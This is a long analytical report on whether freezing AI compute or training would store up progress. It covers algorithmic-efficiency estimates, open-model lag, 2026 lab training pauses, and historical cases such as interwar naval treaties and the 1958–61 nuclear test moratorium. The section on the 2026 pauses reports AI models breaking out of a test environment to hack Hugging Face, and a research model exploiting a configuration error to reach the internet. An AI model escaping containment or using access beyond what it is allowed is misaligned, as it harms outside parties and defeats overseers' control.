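In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen in the slow years. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delays are longer, and the one-week-task milestone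 comes seven years late instead of two.

The evidence for the first step comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size. The length of tasks the models could complete rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. The authors do not consider this evidence decisive, and it doesn't test the second step, which they assumed. Compute, staff and investment all rose together from 2019 to 2025, so data from those years can't show which of them drove algorithmic progress.

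The forecast covers slower growth in compute, not a complete halt, but its equations can be run for a halt as well. Algorithmic progress wouldn't stop at once. The same experiments would keep producing ideas, with each gain harder to find than the last. If efficiency is growing at a rate g when the freeze begins, after t years it has risen by a factor of

(1 + β × g × t)<sup>1/β</sup>

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table starts from the forecast's estimate that algorithms now become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Its last two rows use different assumptions about how well a laboratory can speed up research by running more experiments in parallel.

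| What drives algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain after 1 year of frozen compute | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute makes no difference | 3.5 times | 44 times | 560 times |
| Experiments only; twice as many give 1.4 times the speed | 2.6 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| Experiments only; twice as many give twice the speed | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 7 times |

The three rows are close together after one year but far apart after five. Software would therefore improve considerably during a short chip freeze whichever view is right, but the result of a long freeze depends on a parameter nobody has measured under constant compute. If chips also failed and were not replaced, the last two rows would be lower.

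These two rows leave out the contribution of researchers. An appendix to the forecast gives research labour about two thirds of the weight in finding ideas and compute one third. With those weights, if compute were frozen and staff grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, algorithms would eventually improve about 1.35-fold a year. To keep the pace at 3.5-fold, research labour would have to grow roughly sevenfold every year.

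Human hiring could not do that, but AI agents might. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. A day of agent time accomplishes less than a day of human labour, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed a person to step in. But agent labour is growing quickly enough that the appendix's staffing figures are already out of date. The agents also run on the chips that a freeze would hold fixed, so their work competes with experiments and customers for compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

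Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI expected in 2025 that compute growth would slow even without a law, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. They thought the slowdown would lead to fewer or smaller experiments, and that new algorithms would become harder to discover.

### Finding an idea and proving it

Barnett's count and the slowdown forecast conflict less than they appear to. Eight 2017 chips were enough to invent the transformer, but no small machine could have shown how much it would help in a giant training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates innovations whose benefits depend on compute from those that help at any scale. It estimates the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and reports that some compute-dependent methods help little or even hurt at smaller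 scales. A freeze that held compute far below today's level would leave many such methods undiscovered or set aside as failures.

Under a freeze at the present level, by contrast, developers would still have enough chips for runs as large as today's, so they could use every method that helps at that scale. They would miss methods that help only in runs ten or a hundred times larger, and might not know that such methods existed. After a breakdown, these would count as forgone progress.

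*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses DeepSeek-V3 as a real-world case of whether AI can improve with frozen compute. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for that model. The others came from elsewhere, some from teams with more hardware. Under a worldwide chip freeze, no better-equipped laboratory would exist to supply such innovations.

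### Reaching a known level with less compute

Estimates of the second quantity vary much more. Scher and colleagues used Ho and co-authors' estimate of a threefold fall per year, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold per year for 2023 to 2025.

MIRI's study estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score has fallen, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a range of scores, it lists the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, or halving every 2.9 months. An average weighted by the author's judgment of which lines are most reliable gives about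 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months.

Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba fit the higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that the second came out seven and a half months after the first, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored better.

But the individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and a few unusual models can distort them. For example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The difference arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its level, not because training became ten times more efficient in that week. The author estimates about 20-fold a year, which is lower than the headline figure, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

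One critic in the comments thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so much. The critic first blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, but withdrew this claim when the author reran the numbers without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low, and expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, close to the author's forecast of 20-fold.

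The table lists the main estimates. Its last column shows how long better methods would take, if the rate held, to let a follower match a leader's model with a hundredth of the training compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for the follower to match the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Task length, with post-training | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years |
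| MIRI, median | Benchmark scores, with post-training | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Some of the difference comes from what each study counts. A figure for pretraining alone leaves out gains from training models to reason, which has been one of the main sources of progress since 2023. Recent models also use more compute to answer a question, and a study of training compute counts the resulting improvement but not the extra compute. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on their questions.

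The largest difference is that Ho and co-authors studied how much improved methods add to progress at the frontier, while MIRI measured how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that others have already reached. Followers know that the result is possible and often know roughly how it was achieved. They can also use the stronger model to write training data, or train a smaller model directly on its outputs, which is called distillation. For this reason, a team that Ho worked with in 2025 left distilled models out of its main estimate. When the team ran a calculation like MIRI's in an appendix, it found a median of about 10-fold and a range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and warned that the method was quite unreliable.

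None of these rates is precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions changes certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data. If so, a ban on algorithmic research that didn't cover data would let some of the improvement continue. Good data would also survive a freeze on chips, and whoever bought new machines first could use it immediately.

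The higher rates are most worrying for a freeze whose limits stay fixed while methods improve. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves uninspected would need more than seven years to do that much computation. If the compute needed fell 20-fold a year, a model of the same ability would need 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year later, and the same chips could train it in under five months. The draft's research restrictions would have to work well to prevent this.

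The higher rates are less relevant to recovery after a breakdown. They apply to regaining the last level anyone reached before the freeze, which most developers would not need to do because they would still have the old models. They would want to reach the level AI would have reached by then without the freeze. Nobody would have built a model at that level, so there would be nothing to distill and no proof that a particular approach worked. The frontier rate of about threefold a year is therefore a better guide, but only to the part of the recovery that depends on methods. If one country had secretly gone further during the freeze, others could catch up with it at the higher rates, provided they could learn something about its system.

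Followers also need hardware, which they can't always get quickly. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory in 2025 could rent up to $30 million of compute almost at once, enough for a run of about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Buying up to $1 billion of chips took about half a year, and building a data centre for about $3 billion took one to two years. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, so a determined company can beat these times. All of these times assume that chip factories are running.

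### How far followers trail in practice

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, show how far followers have been behind the best closed models. Epoch AI compares the two on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months.

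Other measures give longer lags. A note of 16 October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the best open model six to seven months behind on tests of hacking skill. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, based on private tests whose questions developers have not seen. That would put the overall lag at seven or eight months.

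The index data offer a rough test of how much models improve without larger training runs. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and scored 142. Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and scored 148. Most of the leading open models released between these two used compute in the same narrow range. The best closed models rose from about 147 to 154 between April and December 2025, so the open models improved nearly as much with only slightly larger runs.

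This is some evidence that a ceiling on training runs would not stop progress below the ceiling. But the estimates mostly cover pretraining and leave out experiments and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. The developers could use more compute for both as the world's stock of chips grew, and a chip freeze would stop that growth. They could also learn from a series of stronger closed models, and a worldwide freeze would stop new ones from appearing.

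A four-month lag also doesn't mean a follower would catch up four months after the leader stopped, because, as in Gan's model, there is less to copy as the gap closes. The figures for open models are most useful for a freeze that only some countries join, where the countries outside it have a fixed target and a working example of it.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned reinforcement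 learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

On 7 August the company also restricted Astra, its next model, to more secure facilities after tests suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, Astra-class models were using 59% less computing power in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra-class models lost, so the total hardly changed. Researchers who were active in August also ran more experiments each, on average, than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025.

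The laboratory moved its chips to other models within days, which favours Belrose's side of the earlier dispute about whether a freeze on training would cut demand for chips. But it already had these chips and expected to go back to Astra soon. Its response does not show whether a company would order new chips after being told that it could not train larger models for five years.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI was already testing Astra when the August restrictions began, so its release was not a burst of stored-up progress.

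Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

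Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August it still insisted that it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of that month it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning.

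These pauses were far too short to store up much progress. If a laboratory's chips grow 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, and its methods improve threefold a year, a two-week pause would add about 7.5% to the effective compute it can use. A three-year pause would multiply it by about 290. A 7.5% gain would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models, so even perfect measurements before and after the pauses could not have shown whether progress caught up.

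The firms also kept the researchers and working data centres that a long freeze might take away, and nobody told chipmakers to stop. Rivals went on training and publishing, which gave a paused laboratory new methods and a reason to hurry back. Even so, OpenAI's teams had to spend part of July and August rebuilding their workflows for the more secure systems. On 18 August, eleven days after the new rules began, a significant number of Astra jobs had still not been moved. The delay came entirely from the new safety requirements, as OpenAI had lost no chips or staff.

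## Historical bans that ended: warships, nuclear tests and a search across technologies

The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so evidence about halts of several years has to come from other technologies. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for it in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, and his answer was "No." Some readers disagreed and suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. Those treaties and the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 are worth examining because in both cases governments deliberately stopped an activity and later resumed it.

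### Several hundred graphs

Heninger looked for cases in which a law, war or other outside event stopped progress in a technology while an important input, such as the engines in cars, kept improving. The technology also had to return quickly to its old trend afterward. He excluded halts with technical causes because they are little help in judging the effects of a policy.

He searched two collections. One held 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technology, most of them series of record performances. The other, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, had 135 entries, most of which tracked average cost and quantity produced. Together they gave him several hundred graphs. He looked for a steady trend followed by a flat stretch and a steep climb back, and then looked for the cause of the flat stretch. He also considered products that governments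 had banned and later legalised.

The graph for optical cables best matched the pattern of a stall followed by rapid catch-up, but the stall had a technical cause and did not result from a ban. Moving from the third to the fourth generation of cable required three changes at once, while most other moves required only one. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed when an old design neared its limits, and sped up when engineers found a new one.

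Land speed records came closest to showing rapid catch-up after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and hardly resumed until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and within about two years the record rose from roughly 400 to 600 miles an hour. This nearly returned it to the 1920 to 1940 trend, and then progress stalled again. Heninger gives the case limited weight because few people cared about the record. If more money had been at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

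Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was total and was fully repealed. Industry became more efficient overall during those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so cheaper ways to produce it might have been available when the ban ended. Heninger found no usable data on production costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which he reads as a sign that costs had not suddenly fallen. This is weak evidence, because the ban ended during the Depression, when people had less money to spend.

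Heninger suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare:

- Bans seldom end completely. In 1974 American biologists halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.
- A ban ends the excitement that brings investors and staff to a new field. Money can return quickly, but people who have changed careers return slowly, if at all.
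- A ban may also slow the input, if the banned technology was one of its main customers.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. In a footnote, Heninger cites Zach Freitas-Groff's study of narrowly decided American state referendums. In that study, the chance that a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then levelled off. If a freeze on AI were as fragile as those policies, it would probably end within a few decades.

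He also points to nuclear power, where American reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until safety regulation reversed the trend. If lost progress piled up, repealing the rules would now make reactors about a million times cheaper, but even enthusiasts hope only for a factor of ten. One reader answered that reactor design has stored up progress, since engineers have developed several better generations that hardly anyone has built. The workforce, mines and factories have shrunk, though, so the reader expects slow growth while people rebuild the industry and faster growth afterwards. The situation would resemble a chip freeze that leaves research alone, where an algorithmic overhang builds up without the hardware to use it.

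Heninger concludes that if a ban on AI ended at all, progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one than catch up rapidly. He still considers an overhang plausible and thinks it would be bad.

### When the input improves by itself

A commenter on the AI Impacts post questioned whether the other technologies are good comparisons for AI. The commenter suggested that most of them advance only as fast as research into the technology itself, so no potential progress builds up during a halt. AI progress may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses.

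Heninger's closest answer is the familiar point that a pause in AI would also slow chip progress, because AI accounts for so much of the demand for chips. Jet engines, by contrast, kept improving while the speed record stood still, because racing cars make up almost none of the market for them.

The one partial success in his search therefore fits both his view and the commenter's, because catch-up followed where an independent market had kept the input advancing. Whether chips would behave like jet engines depends on how many chips other customers buy during a freeze, which Belrose and her critics disagreed about.

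Other readers argued that every technology is held back by its slowest ingredient, and that growth speeds up when that ingredient arrives. Heninger replied that such spurts can look like catch-up growth but have a different mechanism, and that he was asking whether lifting a regulation causes a spurt.

Heninger found the naval treaties harder to dismiss. After readers raised them, he found figures for the total tonnage of the great powers' navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps for Italy's, but not for the others. The blogger behind Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, then persuaded him that the data were unreliable because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some entries seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger added that a navy's size depends mainly on how much of its income a country spends on it, so it is weak evidence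 about technology.

### Battleships under treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy from starting new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and limited later ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. A conference in London in 1930 extended the terms to 1936, according to *British Naval Policy*. The treaty resembles a freeze on chip production more than one on training runs, because it stopped factories from making the most powerful product but let them keep making lesser ones.

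Navies moved their effort to whatever the treaty did not limit. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes the lack of restrictions on ships below 10,000 tons as the most notable gap, and later conferences tried to close it. A 1927 conference failed because Britain and the United States disagreed over cruisers. In 1930 the British government accepted a limit of 50 cruisers, although the Admiralty had long wanted 70. Some countries also cheated, including Italy, which understated the weight of its ships.

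The treaty powers also modernised old battleships and designed new ones during the ban. *Restoring the British Fleet*, a newspaper article of 1936, complains that Britain had thoroughly modernised only one of its battleships, while the Americans and Japanese had modernised many more. It adds that Britain had laid down no battleship since 1922 and could not start the next two until 1937, because the Admiralty still considered itself bound by the treaty. Japanese designers started work in 1934 on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, while Japan was still bound by the treaty's 35,000-ton limit.

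The freeze ended in stages. A second London treaty, signed in 1936, kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the largest gun to 14 inches, but a clause allowed 16-inch guns if Japan stayed out, which it did. According to Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard*, British design studies for bigger ships had begun before anyone invoked the clause. The British nevertheless kept 14-inch guns on the *King George V* class, which they were about to start. The Americans, on a slightly different schedule, changed their *North Carolina* class to 16-inch guns. Navy General Board, a naval history website, attributes the difference to timing, which depended partly on budgets, industrial capacity and the need to keep contractors in work.

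The table compares ships from before the treaties with the first ones afterwards. The last column gives the time from laying the keel to entering service.

| Ship | Keel laid | In service | Designed size (tons) | Building time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Queen Elizabeth* (Britain) | October 1912 | December 1914 | 27,500 | 26 |
| *Pennsylvania* (United States) | October 1913 | June 1916 | 31,400 | 32 |
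| *King George V* (Britain) | January 1937 | December 1940 | 35,000 | 47 |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 35,000 | 41 |
| *Iowa* (United States) | June 1940 | February 1943 | 45,000 | 32 |

The first British ship after the freeze took almost twice as long to build as the *Queen Elizabeth*, although it was only about a quarter larger. The American yards also started slowly, but by 1943 they had built the much bigger *Iowa* as fast as the *Pennsylvania*. The war sped up its construction, so the *Iowa*'s building time does not show how quickly a peacetime industry would have recovered.

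Warship size also did not jump beyond the old trend, except in Japan. In 1921 Britain ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons, then cancelled them because of the Washington treaty. The *King George V*, designed 15 years later, was more than a quarter smaller. The second London treaty partly explains the smaller size, since its limits still applied when work on the ship began. A partial freeze remained after the complete one ended, as Heninger would expect.

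### Armour plate, heavy guns and shipyards

Britain knew that it might lose the ability to build battleships and paid to keep it. In November 1926 a member of parliament pointed out that the country had five armour-plate plants, and that one could make all the armour its permitted cruisers needed until 1931 (Hansard 1926). He asked whether the Admiralty was persuading the makers to keep their plants and technical staff for when heavy shipbuilding resumed. William Bridgeman, the minister responsible, said it was. A week later he explained that every maker received a share of the orders, at prices that covered the higher cost of producing small quantities (Hansard 1926).

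This was a sensible plan for a freeze ending in 1931. But the 1930 extension added more than five years, and the same plants had to last until 1937 with few large orders. According to *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval arms manufacture, by 1937 the government could not rearm as fast as it wanted because of shortages of skills and plant, with severe bottlenecks in large guns and armour plate.

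The bottlenecks in armour and guns are the best evidence that the treaty itself did damage. A shipyard without warship orders can build freighters, but almost nobody except a navy buys thick armour or 14-inch guns. For chips, the comparable loss would be in machines and skills used only in the most advanced factories, such as those for extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

Even so, several other causes were at work:

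- Demand for naval weapons had already collapsed when the First World War ended. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* names four steel companies in Sheffield that specialised in armour, shells and gun forgings, and says nobody in British business felt the aftermath more acutely.
- Until 1932 the British government planned its spending on the assumption that no major war would come within ten years, so it would have bought few battleships even without a treaty.
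- Shipbuilding had too many yards for too few orders, and the Depression made this worse. Between 1925 and 1935 several firms able to build warships collapsed or merged, and others gave up their right to build ships at some of their sites.
- Rearmament wanted everything at once. An industry that had lost nothing might still have run short of gun-makers in 1937, because the army and air force were ordering too.

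Historians also disagree about how much Britain declined. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, calls the decline a persistent myth and says the Admiralty was working to hinder the rise of other naval powers. That is compatible with a shortage of armour plate, because a navy can be strong compared with its rivals even when its suppliers have weakened, particularly if the treaty has held the rivals back as well.

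American aircraft carriers are a better candidate for a rush. One reader of Heninger's post counted eight carriers in the US Navy at the start of the war and 141 built during it, most of them small escort carriers. Counting each small carrier as 30% of a large one, the reader estimated wartime production at more than eight times the starting strength. Aircraft had improved steadily during the treaty years, so the new carriers had far better planes than carriers of the 1920s. This fits the definition of overhang quite well, since the planes had improved while carrier production stood still.

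Naval Gazing objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan. Without the treaties or the war, it argued, the country would have had no more than 30 large carriers in 1945. The Depression and the country's wish to stay out of foreign wars had limited building before 1940, and the war then brought more funding than the treaties had held back. If a military crisis ended a freeze on AI, governments could likewise pay for faster expansion than companies would have chosen.

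### The nuclear test moratorium

The halt in nuclear testing was closer to a freeze on training runs. The United States stopped testing after 30 October 1958 and the Soviet Union after 3 November, while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. Scientists and engineers continued to design bombs and build rockets to carry them.

The testing moratorium rested on separate announcements, not a treaty. The American promise lapsed at the end of 1959, and in January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pledged not to test unless the West did, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. France, which had not joined the moratorium, had exploded four bombs in the Sahara by April 1961. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September.

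The fullest American source is *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history written for the Department of Energy by a physicist who had helped run the tests. According to its foreword, the Soviet Union set off 45 bombs in 65 days and gave every sign of careful preparation. At about one bomb every 35 hours, Soviet designers had almost no time to analyse a result and redesign the next bomb, so they must have had most of the devices ready. Khrushchev had told an American negotiator in July that his scientists wanted a 100-megaton bomb, equal to 100 million tons of TNT. He said they already had rockets able to lift it but needed to test the bomb.

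Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* lists the tests by five-year period:

| Period | Tests | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (megatons) | Largest test (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 61 | 24.5 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| 1961–1965 | 163 | 229.8 | 1.41 | 50 |
| 1966–1970 | 87 | 6.7 | 0.08 | 2.2 |

The 61 tests in the first row took place in the roughly 34 months before the halt, which also lasted 34 months. At that pace, the halt displaced about 61 tests with a combined yield of 24 megatons. The autumn series alone made up for about three quarters of the displaced tests. From September 1961 to the end of 1965, the old pace would have produced about 93 tests. Adding the 61 displaced tests gives 154, close to the 163 that took place. Judging by the number of tests, the Soviet Union seems to have carried out the tests it had put off as well as its usual ones.

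The total yield, however, was nearly four times the figure of about 62 megatons that the same calculation predicts. Stored-up progress may explain part of the excess, because designers had bigger bombs ready and rockets to carry them. But a country can also choose big bombs to frighten its rivals. The tests came during a crisis over Berlin, and the Soviet statement quoted in Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) warned that "the aggressor must know that there is a dependable force" against it.

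The comparison has other weaknesses. Soviet testing had been speeding up before the halt, so assuming a constant pace understates what the halt displaced. From 1963 a treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, which explains much of the fall in yield in the last row. The yield of the largest bomb is uncertain, and the foreword to Ogle's history puts it at 63 megatons. Not every test tried out a new weapon, either. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Soviet Union also tested the effects of nuclear explosions at that Arctic site.

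### How ready the United States was

The United States had prepared far less. It had held 120 tests in Nevada from 1951 to 1958, according to *Battlefield of the Cold War* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006). During the halt it dismantled most of its complex testing equipment in Nevada and the Pacific, and in June 1961 it dissolved the task force that ran tests overseas.

In May 1961 Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote that his laboratory had five nuclear devices to test and that only a lack of suitable facilities prevented it from testing one about every two weeks. The laboratory needed deep holes and the coaxial cable that carries measurements to the surface. In August officials thought that existing preparations would support perhaps four tests with useful measurements. The most recent cable deliveries had arrived one to four months late.

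Officials also held back on purpose because visible preparations might suggest that the United States was negotiating in bad faith, so at the end of August nobody yet had permission to drill new vertical holes. The Soviet Union avoided this problem by preparing in secret. A similar difference could arise under an AI agreement if one government can hide its preparations and the other has to explain them to its press.

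The first American test followed on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet one, but the recovery was slower than this suggests. The general in charge of weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission had told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what the test measured. Tests in the atmosphere, which needed aircraft, ships and island bases, did not resume until April 1962. The United States held 77 tests in 1958, 10 in the last months of 1961 and 96 in 1962, so within about a year it had passed its 1958 pace.

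Underground tests returned sooner, according to Ogle, because research on nuclear rockets, peaceful uses of explosions and detecting foreign tests had kept staff, contractors and tunnels in Nevada. Nothing comparable had kept the Pacific operation together. In the epilogue, written after Ogle's death, four colleagues say the country was better prepared in late 1961 than it would have been a year or more earlier. Readiness fell sharply at first, then partly recovered as the laboratories found related work. During an AI freeze, permitted work such as running existing models or safety research might also keep teams together.

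The high-altitude tests of 1962 went badly at first. In June controllers destroyed one warhead in flight because they had lost track of the missile, and the next missile broke up about a minute after launch, scattering debris over its island base. One of the planned tests succeeded only at the fourth attempt, in October. The moratorium probably wasn't to blame for all of these failures. Engineers traced the break-up to extra test vehicles on the missile, which had disturbed the flow of hot exhaust gas, and a new experiment could have gone wrong that way without any halt.

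American scientists did not expect the halt to have stored up much progress. In July 1961 Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark thought new tests might double the yield per pound of large weapons and make small ones somewhat more efficient. The epilogue reports that most of the weapons tested in the Pacific in 1962 worked very well. Later underground tests exposed faults in other weapons.

Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that the laboratory had certified some untested weapons during the moratorium. Some passed their later tests and others failed. He also said the laboratory had lost many people from its weapons programme, whereas Ogle writes that most of the experienced testers stayed. Thorn and Ogle may have meant different groups, since designing a bomb and testing one are separate jobs.

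Thorn was arguing against a new test ban, and his laboratory had an interest in further tests. But his basic point is plausible and applies to AI. Designers who cannot test their ideas accumulate good and bad ones without knowing which are which. After a freeze on training runs, laboratories would have many untested methods, and some of the first giant runs would probably fail.

Nuclear testing also shows that a country can lose its skills in banned work during a long freeze. After the treaty of 1963 banned atmospheric tests, the American government promised to stay ready to resume them. The Air Force supplied special aircraft, and staff rehearsed with them. But resumption came to seem less likely, other programmes competed for the money, and the effort had effectively ended by 1975. Ten years later almost nobody with relevant experience was left. Underground testing, which the treaty still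 allowed, continued throughout, and those skills survived. The National Security Archive says the treaty helped the arms race along by making underground tests routine.

### How much a handful of cases can show

Heninger looked at several hundred graphs, but most of them could not have shown an overhang, because most technologies have never gone through a halt imposed from outside. To judge how common overhang is, we need to know how many such halts ended and how many of those led to rapid growth. He names one case of faster growth but doesn't count the other halts that ended. If only four or five ended in total, one partial example would be consistent with overhang being fairly common.

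The collections also favour technologies with long, continuous records. A product destroyed by a ban would leave a shorter record or none, so the slowest recoveries could be missing. The cases his readers proposed have the opposite bias. People remember the American carriers and the Soviet tests because a dramatic build-up followed, and nobody would have thought to suggest a ban that ended quietly.

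Both large cases also ended during an international crisis, when governments were spending heavily on weapons, so it is impossible to say how quickly battleships or bombs would have returned in a calm decade. This matters less to someone who expects an AI freeze to end because rival powers no longer trust each other, since the 1930s and 1961 are then fair comparisons.

None of these technologies could help with its own recovery, as AI might. One of Heninger's readers pointed out that faster planes cannot be used to invent their successors, and shipyards in 1937 had to wait for people to relearn how to make heavy guns.

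## Studies of know-how lost when production stops

British arms-makers ran short of skilled workers and plant in 1937, but their troubles had several causes. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of lost skill by tracking how much labour each ship or aircraft took as output rose and fell. Their results apply mainly to a freeze on chip production. A freeze on algorithm research would put research teams at risk instead, and economists have studied the loss of such teams much less.

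### A learning curve that decays

A learning curve links the cost of a product to the number the factory has already made:

cost of the next unit = cost of the first unit × E<sup>−b</sup>

E is accumulated experience, usually counted in units produced, and b determines how quickly costs fall. If each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20%, the learning rate is 20% and b is about 0.32, because 2<sup>−0.32</sup> is roughly 0.8.

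The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published this pattern for airframes in 1936. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call it a learning curve. Costs can also fall with volume because a company buys better machines or orders parts in bulk, and these savings can last even if workers forget what they learned.

To allow for forgetting, economists let experience decay:

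experience this month = λ × experience last month + units made this month

Here λ is the share of experience that survives each month. During a halt the factory makes nothing, so after t months only λ<sup>t</sup> of its experience remains, and

cost on restart ÷ old cost = λ<sup>−bt</sup>

Unit costs after a long halt depend heavily on how much experience survives each month. With a learning rate of 20% and a five-year halt, 95% monthly retention leaves less than 5% of the experience, and the first units after the restart cost about 2.7 times as much as the last ones before the halt. With 99% monthly retention, 55% is left and they cost about 1.2 times as much. These two retention rates are illustrative.

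The formula also gives the speed of recovery. Suppose the factory had run at a steady rate for many years and returns to that rate immediately. With 95% retention, the cost drops from 2.7 times its old level to about 1.3 times within a year and 1.1 times within two. With 99% retention, the cost starts at 1.2 times its old level and is still about 1.15 times after two years. When know-how fades quickly, costs depend mostly on recent production, so recent practice is enough to restore them. The calculation is optimistic in assuming an immediate return to full output, which requires machines, suppliers and trained people.

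### Liberty ships

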